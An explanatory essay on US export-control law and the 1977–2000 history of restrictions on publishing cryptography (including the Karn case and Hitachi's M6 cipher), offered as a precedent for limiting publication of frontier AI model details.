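# Export controls on cipher specifications as a precedent for restricting publication of frontier AI model details

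## How export law treats information

Export controls are laws that limit what people may send out of a country or hand over to foreigners. Most of them concern goods such as machine tools and microchips, but the United States and other countries also apply them to information, so a blueprint or a computer program can need a licence too. For much of the twentieth century the US government used these laws to restrict cryptography, the techniques that keep messages secret. Such controls affected the scientific literature. *Mod n Cryptanalysis, with Applications against RC5P and M6* (Kelsey, Schneier and Wagner, 1999) analyses a family of ciphers from the Japanese company Hitachi and notes in a footnote that "no full description of M6 is publicly available, due to export considerations".

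Frontier AI models, the most capable systems of their day, raise the same question of whether a government could use export law to keep a model's workings secret. The answer depends first on what the developer would disclose.

### What a developer can disclose

A cipher's specification is a full written description from which a programmer can build a working copy. It can be very short; Kelsey and colleagues print the repeating core of one cipher, RC5P, in six lines of additions and rotations. The nearest AI counterpart is a training report, in which a laboratory records its data, network architecture, methods and settings. The parallel is loose because a competent programmer can quickly turn a cipher specification into a working cipher on any computer, whereas the reader of a training report still has to find the data and pay for the computing power.

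Source code contains much of the same knowledge in a form that people can read and computers can process. Examples include a C program that implements the cipher and a Python program that trains or runs a model.

Object code is the version of a program that the machine executes, such as the encryption built into a downloaded web browser. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are similar in that anyone who has them and the architecture can run the model, but nobody can tell how it works by reading the numbers. Unlike object code, which a compiler produces from readable source code, weights come from training and have no equivalent source text.

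Finally, a developer can keep all of this to itself and let outsiders use the running system, so that they receive only its outputs. For example, a bank's server can encrypt a customer's message and return the result, and an AI company's server can answer a prompt. Whether even this can count as releasing a model came into dispute in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models.

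### How a US export licence works

*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains that three US departments share responsibility for export controls. The Treasury enforces sanctions. The State Department licenses weapons exports under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which covered most encryption until 1996. The Commerce Department regulates exports of civilian goods, software and technology with possible military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under a 2018 statute.

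An exporter first determines whether an item is "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), meaning that it falls within the jurisdiction of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Everything in the United States is subject to the EAR, and so is everything of US origin wherever it is, unless an exclusion applies. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* states that being subject to the EAR does not by itself mean an item needs a licence. The exporter next looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Encryption software is listed under 5D002 and the technology for it under 5E002. Each entry gives reasons for control, such as national security, and a chart shows which countries require a licence for those reasons. Some exports then qualify for a licence exception, which is a standing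 permission to export without a licence. The one for encryption, License Exception ENC, covers much ordinary trade. An exporter who still needs a licence applies to BIS and must wait for its decision before exporting the item.

Items not on the list are labelled EAR99 and mostly need no licence. BIS can still require one because of who the recipient is or what they plan to do. It can also send a single company a confidential "is-informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately. AI software has largely stayed off the list. Cremean found that AI controls had mainly covered hardware, and that the few software controls applied only to niche, closed-weight systems.

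### Technology, export and release

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines technology as the information necessary to develop, produce, use, install, maintain or repair an item. The information can take any form, including formulae, diagrams, engineering specifications and what a visitor learns by looking. A cipher specification easily fits this definition, and training details also fit because they are necessary for producing a model. Software is a separate category with its own entries on the Commerce Control List.

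An export can be "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", including an email. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens, US permanent residents or people with refugee or asylum status. A 2012 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *"Deemed Export" FAQs* gives the example of an Indian national with permanent residency in the United Kingdom, whom an exporter should treat as British. A licence is necessary only if sending the same technology to the person's country would require one. BIS justified the rule by arguing that nothing discloses design know-how more effectively than working side by side in a laboratory.

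A deemed export requires a release. Under section 734.15 of the EAR, a release occurs when a foreign person's inspection of an item "reveals" technology or source code, or when people exchange them in speech or writing. The earlier wording was looser. The 2012 FAQs treated technology as released once it was "available to foreign nationals for visual inspection". The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) then rewrote the definitions. According to the June 2026 Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the bureau explained at the time that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release and that potential access is not one. On that reading, a foreign engineer does not receive what is stored on a server just by working in the same building.

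### Why source code and object code part ways

The deemed-export rule covers source code "but not object code", probably because it is meant to stop foreign colleagues from learning how something works. A programmer can learn an algorithm by reading its source code, but can run the compiled program every day without learning it. Engineers can reconstruct source code from object code with effort, as the Harvard Law Review points out, but BIS still left object code out. The exclusion matters only inside the United States, because sending a disk of object code out of the country is an export like any other shipment.

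Encryption source code has its own definition of export in Section 734.17, which covers sending it abroad or transferring it to a foreign embassy or affiliate inside the United States. The *Export Compliance FAQ* from the Harvard CfA, an astrophysics centre, explains that showing encryption source code to foreign nationals in the country is therefore not a deemed export, although the deemed-export rule does cover encryption technology. AI code has no such exemption, so if BIS put a training program on the control list, a company might need a licence to let a foreign employee in California read it.

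Weights are harder to classify. People cannot read them, which suggests that they are object code. The Harvard Law Review essay nonetheless concludes that access to weights is probably a release of technology, and cites the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who calls them "the actual technology item itself". A rule of January 2025 also treated the weights of certain models as technology, giving them the number 4E091 (E stands for technology), but BIS rescinded the rule in May 2025. A laboratory's foreign employees in the United States can handle weights without a licence if weights are object code, but many will need one if weights are technology and BIS lists them.

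### Publication and fundamental research

Section 734.7 removes published information from the EAR. Unclassified technology or software counts as published once its owner has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example through a library, an open conference or a public website. The exclusion also lets an author send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers before publication, provided the author intends it to become public if a journal accepts it. The general rule does not require anyone to ask BIS first. BIS still controls some encryption software and certain files for making firearms after they are published, but neither exception mentions AI models.

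A laboratory may need a licence to email a controlled training method to one partner in Shanghai, but it needs none to post the same method publicly. This makes sense if the aim is to police private transfers, because licensing one more copy achieves nothing once the information is public. It makes much less sense if publication itself causes the harm, as people have feared with both strong ciphers and powerful models.

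The fundamental research exclusion, in section 734.8, covers results that are not yet public. It applies to research in science, engineering or mathematics of the kind that people in the field ordinarily publish and share broadly, as long as the researchers intend to publish and have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A sponsor may check a draft for its own trade secrets, or delay it briefly to protect a patent, without affecting the exclusion. According to the 2012 FAQs, the exclusion no longer applies if a company reserves the right to decide which findings appear. The exclusion covers only what comes out of the research, so controlled technology supplied to the researchers stays controlled.

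The protection ends when a researcher or company decides to keep a result proprietary, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then treats the result as subject to the EAR. Developers of most closed AI models hold the weights and many of the training details as trade secrets, so neither exclusion applies. BIS therefore has jurisdiction over this material while the company keeps it secret but, under the general rule, loses jurisdiction if the company publishes it.

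### One algorithm in three places

Suppose a cryptographer at an American company has designed a new encryption algorithm that the company has kept confidential. The table shows how the EAR treats three things she might do with it.

| What she does | Written description | Source code | Object code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails it to a colleague abroad | Export | Export | Export |
| Shows it to a foreign student in Boston | Deemed export | No export | No export |
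| Prints it in a journal | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR on paper; extra conditions for electronic copies | Unlikely to arise |

Whether a researcher needs a licence to email an unpublished encryption algorithm to a colleague abroad depends on the destination. License Exception ENC allows technology for unpublished cryptography to go to users in a listed group of countries, according to the Harvard CfA guidance. For other destinations, she should expect to apply for a licence. Encrypting the email does not remove this requirement. Under section 734.18, sending properly encrypted technology is not an export, but if she knows that the key will let her colleague read the algorithm, giving him the key needs the same authorisation as giving him the algorithm. If the colleague is her co-author on a paper they mean to submit, the description already counts as published, and she can send it without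 a licence.

If she shows the student the written description in Boston, she is exporting encryption technology to the student's country, unless the student is a US permanent resident. The description falls outside the EAR if she teaches it in a university's catalogue course. She is also allowed to let the student read the source code, which is odd because the code contains everything in the description. But BIS warned in its 2012 FAQs that she may need authorisation if she uses the code to give a foreign national technical assistance.

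A journal article needs no export licence. Official guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), since replaced, applied this even to an author whose Department of Energy grant required clearance before publication. The paper was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), although an author who broke the terms of the grant could face penalties under other laws. Printed encryption source code is also outside the EAR, but the same code in electronic form remains subject to them until it meets further conditions.

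### Prior restraint

The Harvard Law Review essay describes the publication exclusion, together with a similar exemption in sanctions law, as a way of writing First Amendment values into the regulations. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech and of the press, and US courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, a government bar on speech before it is published, which they presume to be unconstitutional. In Near v. Minnesota (1931) the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let a judge shut down a newspaper, and in 1971 it refused to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. A penalty after publication at least lets the public hear the speech and requires the government to prove its case, whereas a prior restraint may keep the public from ever learning what was suppressed.

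An author who needs a licence to publish must stay silent until an official approves, and the official can refuse or delay. A licence to ship a machine involves much the same paperwork, but it holds up a sale. Exporting a milling machine expresses nothing, so the exporter has no speech to protect and the government can rely on its ordinary power over foreign trade. Requiring a laboratory to get a licence before publishing a training report would restrict speech. Source code and weights are harder to classify, because the file that a developer publishes is also a working part of a machine.

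## US controls on publishing cryptography, 1977 to 2000

Until the 1970s, almost all work on strong ciphers was done by the military or its contractors, so the US government had little reason to worry about publication. In 1977 it adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with a 56-bit key based on work at IBM, to protect its own unclassified data. At about the same time, university researchers invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. Papers, books and conferences on cryptography followed these developments.

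In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) say the government wanted the same control over cryptography research that it claimed over atomic energy, where information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. They call the attempt "a dramatic failure", but argue that later controls on products were remarkably effective. Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography, and both he and Landau worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker whose industry wanted looser rules.

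### Research papers and patents

In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that had published some of the new papers and was about to hold a symposium on cryptography. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* quotes the start of his letter, in which he complains that IEEE groups had been "publishing and exporting" articles in a field that the ITAR covered. On his reading, a journal with foreign readers was exporting whatever it printed, and he warned that the society and its authors might face prosecution under the laws against arms trafficking.

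Meyer gave only his home address, but he worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own. Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982) recounts that the IEEE held the symposium anyway. Professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing, and the government took no action. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, NSA director from 1977 to 1981, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) also describes the warning as unofficial.

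The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave the government a more direct power. If the head of a defence agency believes that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the applicant to keep it secret. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later the Patent Office told Davida that he could face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. It didn't explain why, how long the order would last or whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. Both cases drew protests and press coverage, and the government lifted the orders in June and October 1978.

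Few safeguards limited such orders. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, includes testimony from a Patent Office official that his office would impose any secrecy order the NSA requested, although it might first raise a question. The committee found that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate. Inman blamed the 1978 orders on careless use of the law and said that a board of senior NSA staff now had to approve each order. The agency had rescinded 62 orders in one recent year and kept seven, six of which covered inventions more than 40 years old. But the Act applies only to people who seek a patent, so researchers who published without seeking one were outside it.

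In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the executive branch, sent a memorandum on the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) to Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser. The office later summarised its reasoning in *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (U.S. Department of Justice, 1981). As written, the regulations required a licence before anyone gave technical data to a foreign national, which could include almost any talk or discussion with a foreigner in the room. The office concluded that this prior restraint was unconstitutional when applied to cryptographic ideas that scientists had developed privately.

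The lawyers thought review before publication might be constitutional if the government defined precisely what it could refuse and had to go to court promptly to defend each refusal. The State Department's proposed 1980 revision still lacked the requirement to go to court.

Inman told Congress that he disagreed with the 1978 opinion and that it did not bind the NSA. The Justice Department and Press had kept the opinion unpublished, and it became public only when a House subcommittee put it into a hearing record in February 1980.

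Inman preferred a 1978 court decision, *United States v. Edler Industries*. Edler, an American aerospace firm, had sold technical help to a French company without a licence, which the State Department refused to grant. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the government could control such deals, but it ordered a new trial because the trial court had read the regulations too broadly. The Ninth Circuit read them to cover only information directly related to items on the munitions list. If the information also had peaceful uses, the exporter had to know, or have reason to know, that the buyer intended a military use.

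The Justice Department's lawyers accepted this ruling in 1981 but refused to extend it to ordinary publication. They distinguished a firm whose advice is part of a transaction with a foreign manufacturer from a speaker who has no link to any foreign enterprise, even if she realises that someone may take her ideas abroad. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984) gives the examples of a university lecturer and an engineer who talks theory with foreign friends at home. The lawyers allowed for exceptions in special circumstances, such as "a grave and immediate threat to national security". In July 1981, they had also found that the Commerce Department's draft rules on civilian technical data imposed an unconstitutional prior restraint.

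### Voluntary review

The NSA also tried to influence research through the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American university research. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the NSF and suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. Two years earlier, the NSF's lawyers had looked for a legal basis for a similar claim and found none. The NSF agreed to send grant proposals to the NSA for comment, but would not accept unexplained recommendations against funding.

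In August 1980 the NSF told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the RSA public-key cipher, that it would not fund parts of his project. The NSA wanted to fund them itself. Adleman said he would not take the NSA's money, partly because he worried about the terms. The NSF approved his grant that December, but required him to report any results that might need classification and to withhold them for up to 60 days while officials decided whether to classify them. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) objected to the same terms for his colleague Ronald Rivest and negotiated different wording.

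The Public Cryptography Study Group, which the American Council on Education set up in 1980, proposed a more general arrangement. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. It recommended that the NSA invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could ask for an opinion from a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and publishers would be free to ignore the process. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

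By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers in this way and found security problems in two, which it resolved with the people involved. Wallerstein doubted that other sciences could easily match this record, because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who mostly knew each other and published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the reviewing agency used the subject in its daily work. The NSA was not satisfied either. It worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one with a radical breakthrough, could slip through while the journal and the agency were reviewing it at the same time.

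The arrangement broke down in 1989 over a paper by Ralph Merkle, another pioneer of public-key cryptography, then at Xerox. It described Khufu and Khafre, two ciphers that ran quickly in software. Xerox submitted the paper to the NSA, which asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox apparently agreed. John Gilmore, a programmer, then got a copy from an outside reviewer and posted it to an internet discussion group, apparently against Merkle's wishes. The paper appeared at a conference the next year. The NSA could persuade a large company not to publish, but it could not control everyone who already had a copy.

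### Munitions rules and the 40-bit limit

Products were easier to control. The State Department treated nearly all encryption as a munition, including encryption software for ordinary offices, and every export needed its own approved licence naming the product and the customer. Approval could take weeks or months, and manufacturers who sold through shops and distributors often did not know the final customer. The department could refuse a licence even when the customer could buy an equivalent product from another country, whereas the rules for civilian goods took foreign availability into account. American allies, including Japan, the home of Hitachi's partly published M6 cipher, coordinated their export controls with the United States through a body called COCOM.

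In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, on a faster export route for products that used approved algorithms with keys of no more than 40 bits. Both approved algorithms were RSA trade secrets, so outside researchers could not read about the first ciphers to benefit from easier export.

A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles that number. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of 1992 could find such a key by the crudest methods in about a month. At that speed, a 56-bit key would take 65,536 times as long, or roughly 5,500 years. Business plans and personnel files needed protection for longer than a month.

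Even 40-bit encryption could have made the NSA's work harder if enough people had used it. Interception equipment must select which messages to record within a fraction of a second. An encrypted message stands out when few people encrypt, so the agency can store it for later. If many people encrypt, the agency can no longer tell which messages matter, and storing them all would fill its disks. The government therefore had reason to limit how widely people used encryption as well as how strong it was.

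No such deal could cover free software. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer with no previous experience in cryptography, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program whose keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. It soon spread over the internet. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated him for more than a year before the government dropped the case without explanation. During this period MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read. The government did not challenge the book. Anyone abroad could buy it, scan the pages and compile the program.

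### The Karn case

Phil Karn, a Qualcomm engineer acting on his own behalf, set out to show how odd this distinction was. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether the ITAR covered Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook whose fifth part prints the source code of several ciphers. The department replied in March that the ITAR did not cover the book, but added that this answer did not apply to the disks readers could order from the author. Karn then asked about a disk containing the code from part five, and the department classified it as a "defense article" on the munitions list. After two internal appeals failed, he sued in September 1995.

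In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Richey of the federal district court in Washington ruled for the government on every point. The Arms Export Control Act bars courts from reviewing the designation of items as defence articles. Karn argued that the bar covered only the wording of the munitions list and that a court could still decide whether his disk was on it. Richey disagreed because this would let every exporter who disliked a classification go to court.

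But the Act could not block constitutional claims, so Richey had to consider whether the rule violated the First Amendment. He assumed, without deciding, that the amendment protected source code. The government said it controlled the disk because more encryption abroad would make foreign communications harder to read, not because it disapproved of anything Karn wanted to express. Given that reason, Richey applied a test from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 case about burning draft cards. Under this test, a rule that limits speech only incidentally can stand if the government has the power to make it, it serves an important interest, and it restricts no more speech than necessary.

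Karn replied that the restriction achieved nothing, because people abroad could already get the same algorithms from the internet and other sources, and some were so weak that the NSA could break them. Richey refused to weigh this argument because the President had decided that the spread of encryption would harm the country, and courts should not second-guess foreign policy. He added that without the control, more encryption products would be available to foreign intelligence targets. He also noted that Karn had not identified any barrier to spreading the same information in other forms, so the book's free export, which Karn had cited to show that the rule was absurd, helped the government show that the rule was narrow.

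Karn also argued that treating the book and the disk differently was so arbitrary that it denied him due process under the Fifth Amendment. To defeat this claim, the government needed only a rational basis for the distinction, and Karn had conceded that the printed code took more time and effort to use. In *The Applied Cryptography Case*, Karn (2000) mocked the idea that foreigners could not type. The reasoning does have a weakness here, because once one person abroad has typed in or scanned the code, everyone else can copy the file.

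Richey did not decide whether the ITAR's controls on technical data were a prior restraint, the problem that the Justice Department had identified in 1978. Karn had made that argument, but Richey held that Karn had no standing to raise it because the State Department had treated his disk as software. The State Department had also said in 1984 that it would read those controls as narrowly as the *Edler* court had.

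### The source code clause of 1996

In November 1996, while Karn's appeal was pending, President Clinton's Executive Order 13026 moved most encryption from the State Department's munitions list to Commerce Department control, and an interim rule put the change into effect on 30 December. The appeals court sent Karn's case back without deciding whether Richey was right.

The move could have ended the controls on the disk, since the EAR did not normally apply to publicly available software. But the new rule made an exception for electronic encryption code, even if it was already on the internet. This wrote the distinction between uncontrolled printed code and controlled electronic code into the EAR. In 1997, Patel, a federal judge in California, found in Daniel Bernstein's separate lawsuit that this special treatment of encryption made the rule an unconstitutional prior restraint.

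Karn asked the Commerce Department about his disk in July 1997, and it replied a month later. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commodity Classification Request for Contents of Computer Diskette* (1997) explains that the President had ordered the department to regulate encryption software as a product because of its "functional capacity", meaning what a computer could do with the code, rather than any information a reader might learn from it. The department therefore treated the software like an encryption machine. It did not control three programs on the disk, which were hash functions. These compute a short fingerprint of a file and do not hide its contents.

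The order also removed the basis for Karn's argument about foreign availability. Clinton had determined that encryption exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and that the government could not discuss the facts in public or in court without exposing classified information. The EAR's usual provisions on foreign availability therefore did not apply to encryption transferred from the munitions list, so an exporter could no longer defeat a control by showing that comparable products were available abroad.

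The clause at least made the government's position more defensible than it had been in 1978, because the government no longer asked cryptographers to get a licence for their papers and claimed authority only over files that a machine could run after a routine conversion. But programmers share many of their ideas as source code, and by the late 1990s an author who could publish only on paper was at a serious disadvantage.

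### From 56 bits to the January 2000 rules

The government was meanwhile offering longer keys in return for access to messages. In 1993 it proposed replacing DES with the Clipper system, which had an 80-bit cipher but left copies of the keys with federal agencies. Few people adopted it. In summer 1996 a National Research Council panel of 16 experts, 13 of them with security clearances, advised that DES products should be easy to export. Late that year the government offered to let companies export products with 56-bit DES fairly freely for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain the key. It dropped the key-recovery condition in September 1998.

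By then 56-bit keys were too short to be secure. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had found a 56-bit DES key in under three days with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000. Customers around the world had come to expect 128-bit keys, which took little more computation to use.

Congress was also moving to loosen the controls. A bill to do so passed five House committees in 1999 and was on its way to a vote when Vice President Al Gore announced on 16 September that the administration would change the rules itself. Diffie and Landau call this a capitulation, but say it let the executive branch keep its discretion, because regulations are easier to change than a statute.

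The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000, and key length largely stopped mattering. Companies could export "retail" products, which were sold widely with little customisation, after a one-time review that was supposed to take 30 days. For other products, the rules depended mainly on the customer, and selling to foreign governments remained harder than selling to companies. Equipment for protecting large communications networks did not count as retail. According to Diffie and Landau, national communication systems were the main target of American interception, so the government had kept the controls that mattered most to it.

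Authors could now post freely available source code online as long as they notified the government. An earlier version of *The Applied Cryptography Case* (Karn, 1999) reported that a new judge had granted Karn a hearing on the evidence in February 1999, but once his disk had become exportable, Karn let the case be dismissed as moot. He wrote that he had got everything he wanted "for all practical purposes". No appeals court had ruled on his constitutional claims.

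In June 2000 the European Union announced the end of encryption export controls among its members and close partners. The United States followed in July by dropping licence requirements for the same countries.

Parts of this system survive, including the extra conditions for source code in electronic form. Until 2021, anyone who published such code online had to email the government a copy or a link. Since then, the government has required notice only for "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means proprietary or unpublished methods. Object code compiled from qualifying public source code is also exempt from the controls, but some commercial products still need a government review before export. Diffie and Landau objected that even the notice requirement might be an unconstitutional prior restraint, and that it served little purpose because intelligence agencies presumably watch the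 web anyway.

### Weakened products

The limits on key length affected Americans as well as foreigners. Netscape made a US edition of its web browser with 128-bit keys and an international edition with 40-bit keys. Downloading the US edition was so inconvenient that most people used the international one, even in the United States.

Other companies sold only a weak version. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and maintaining two versions that had to work together was expensive. If a company sold a stronger product at home, foreign customers would also know they were getting second best. Encryption works best when engineers build it into a system from the start, so companies could not easily add it later for the home market. Diffie and Landau argue that the government came to value the controls at least as much for this domestic effect as for the foreign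 one. The government had never seriously tried to get Congress to restrict encryption inside the country.

Many servers and browsers kept supporting the weak export ciphers long after the government stopped requiring them in 2000, so that old software could still connect. In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, a flaw that allowed an attacker on the network to force some connections to use the 512-bit RSA keys of the export era. Such keys had been hard to break in the 1990s, but by 2015 anyone could break one in hours on rented computers for about $100. Two months later another team disclosed Logjam, a similar weakness in connections that used the Diffie-Hellman method of agreeing on a key. The team estimated it could compromise connections to about 7 per cent of the secure sites among the million most popular. Browser makers and website operators had to remove the old options.

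### Whether the controls bought time

Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, acknowledge that the United States used export controls for fifty years to prevent the widespread use of cryptography, and that the policy succeeded for forty of them. Researchers had published public-key cryptography by 1977, and bookshops in the 1990s sold Schneier's book, which contained working code for strong ciphers. Yet most people were still using weak encryption or none at all at the end of the decade. This delay was valuable to an agency that sorts through huge volumes of traffic, even though any determined person could have encrypted a message properly.

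It is harder to know how much of the delay the controls caused. For most of those forty years there was little demand to suppress. The House committee recorded that American exports of cryptographic devices were worth $800,000 in fiscal 1978 and $1.8 million the year after. Diffie and Landau themselves point out that encryption was difficult to build into communication systems, that it was of little use until most people had it, and that demand from American customers was too weak to make companies bear the cost of separate versions. The case that the controls caused delay is strongest for the 1990s, when companies shipped 40-bit products even though they had customers for strong encryption. Even for that decade, outsiders cannot measure what the intelligence agencies gained, because the evidence is classified.

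Those who think the controls failed can point out that they kept little secret. The IEEE symposium went ahead, Merkle's paper appeared, and PGP spread around the world. By 1997 the code on Karn's disk had been on foreign websites for years. A foreign government or a careful criminal could obtain strong encryption, while ordinary users relied on whatever came with their software. The controls also gave foreign companies a chance to win security-conscious customers. Open-source software weakened the controls further, since programmers abroad could add strong encryption to an American program if they had its source code.

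Richey answered this kind of argument by saying that fewer products would still be available with the controls than without them. He was probably right, but this supports only the limited claim that the United States slowed the spread of finished, convenient products from companies it could identify and punish. It was much less successful at slowing the spread of knowledge, and after 1978 its own lawyers doubted that it could constitutionally require a license to publish private research at all.

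*An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015), a blog post for the security company F-Secure, quotes Inman as later saying that he should have taken more interest in how quickly the researchers could make their systems available, and less in whether they would damage the NSA's ability to collect intelligence.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. Neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress joined him, and he dropped the idea within weeks. Diffie and Landau attribute the lack of support partly to the agencies' growing reliance on traffic analysis, which studies who is communicating with whom and works even when the messages are unreadable. If they are right, the agencies had adapted to strong encryption by then, though the years of delay may have helped them do so.

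## Hitachi's M6 cipher, published only in part

M6 is a family of block ciphers, which encrypt data in blocks of a fixed size. Hitachi proposed it in 1997 for IEEE 1394, a standard for connecting personal computers to other devices that is better known as FireWire. M6 would encrypt films and other copyrighted material as they crossed the cable, because film studios feared that people would use such digital links to make unlimited perfect copies. Hitachi, a Japanese company, withheld part of its own specification, apparently because of export rules, whereas Karn and Merkle's readers had fought to get American ciphers into circulation.

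The project began in the United States. According to *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Digital Transmission Licensing Administrator (DTLA), film, electronics and computer companies formed a group in 1996, after suggestions from Congress, to study ways of protecting digital video. The group called for proposals in 1997, and Hitachi's M6 submission is dated 25 April of that year. In February 1998 Hitachi, Intel, Matsushita, Sony and Toshiba proposed a joint design, which Intel announced in *Digital Content Protection Solution Proposed by Leading Consumer Electronics, Computer Companies* (1998). The design became Digital Transmission Content Protection (DTCP), and the five companies set up the DTLA to license it.

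### What outsiders could read

Kelsey and colleagues had a general description of the M6 family from Hitachi's 1997 submission and one complete example from a draft standard by Hitachi, Matsushita and Sony. The example encrypts 64 bits at a time in ten rounds of simple operations such as additions and rotations. M6 keys are usually 40 bits long but can be up to 64.

The draft also suggested making other members of the family by reordering the operations, replacing some of them or rotating the data by different amounts. These changes could differ in every round. The name M6 therefore covers many ciphers. A programmer could build the example from public information, but could not match a commercial product without knowing which variation the companies had chosen. The example came from an early draft, so the companies may not have used it.

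### The source of the export claim

The only evidence that export rules kept the rest secret is the footnote in the 1999 paper, which cites a personal communication of 19 March 1999 from a "T. Kazuo". Kazuo is a Japanese given name, and the paper's bibliography lists a K. Takaragi as a co-author of the 1991 research behind M6 and of a 1998 article on a similar cipher called MX. The informant was therefore probably Kazuo Takaragi, who was still writing about security in Hitachi's journal in 2005 (Takaragi 2005, *情報セキュリティ技術*, "Information Security Technologies").

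If that identification is right, the claim came from someone likely to know Hitachi's reasons. But Kelsey and colleagues passed on only the phrase "due to export considerations", without naming a country, a law or an official decision. The phrase could refer to a refused licence, but it could equally mean that Hitachi never applied for one because the process was slow, or that its lawyers were being careful.

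### Japan's controls

Japan belonged to COCOM until the organization dissolved in 1994. In 1996 Japan joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, a looser agreement among 33 countries on what to control, with each country making its own licensing decisions.

Japan then tightened its controls on encryption exports while relaxing those on many other products. In September 1996 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began to require approval for any foreign encryption order worth more than 50,000 yen, then about $450, according to McCullagh's *The Japan Factor* (1996). McCullagh gives the previous limit as 10 million yen, but the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey of encryption policy around the world, gives it as 1 million.

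Baker (1997), a former general counsel of the NSA, explains in *Encryption* that Japanese companies used to ship encryption to friendly countries without an individual licence. By October 1997 they needed one for every encryption export, whatever the destination. MITI had no written criteria for granting licences. Baker assumed that officials looked at the key length, the algorithm and the intended use, but exporters could only guess, and the policy could change without notice. A preliminary draft of the OECD's *Inventory of Controls on Cryptography Technologies* (1998) also lists Japan as requiring a licence for all cryptographic products and deciding each case individually. The Electronic Privacy Information Center adds that the law covered intangible exports as well as physical ones, and that some companies' waiting times had grown from a few weeks to more than a month.

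These rules make the footnote believable. Kelsey and Schneier worked in Minneapolis and Wagner in Berkeley, so if they had asked Hitachi for the full description of M6, the company would probably have needed a licence to send it and could not have predicted MITI's answer. A Hitachi engineer would have had good reason to decline and to cite export controls.

It is less clear that Japanese law prevented Hitachi from publishing M6 to everyone. Japan based its controls on the Wassenaar list, which exempts technology "in the public domain". But a secret specification is not in the public domain until someone publishes it, and the OECD did not record whether Japan also exempted first-time publication, as the US regulations did.

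Japan and its partners were also loosening controls on copy protection by the time of the footnote. In February 1998 MITI eased exports of products it considered less sensitive, including DVD and pay-television devices. In December 1998 the Wassenaar countries agreed to control most encryption products only above 56 bits and to exempt those that protect intellectual property. A 40-bit cipher for films was below the threshold and fit the exemption. These changes do not prove that Hitachi was free to publish a design document in March 1999, because they applied to products and each country still had to adopt the Wassenaar changes itself. But they make it unlikely that Japanese officials regarded M6 as especially sensitive.

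Hitachi was also open about other ciphers. It presented MULTI2, which Japan later adopted for digital satellite broadcasting, to a Japanese computing society in 1989, when COCOM's rules still applied, and added it to an international register of ciphers in 1994. In March 1999, the same month as the personal communication, Hitachi registered M8, a cipher it had developed from M6. The public description of M8 is complete enough for a programmer to implement the cipher, and the register entry includes sample results for checking the program. Hitachi's *仕様書 MULTI-S01暗号* (2000) specifies another cipher, MULTI-S01.

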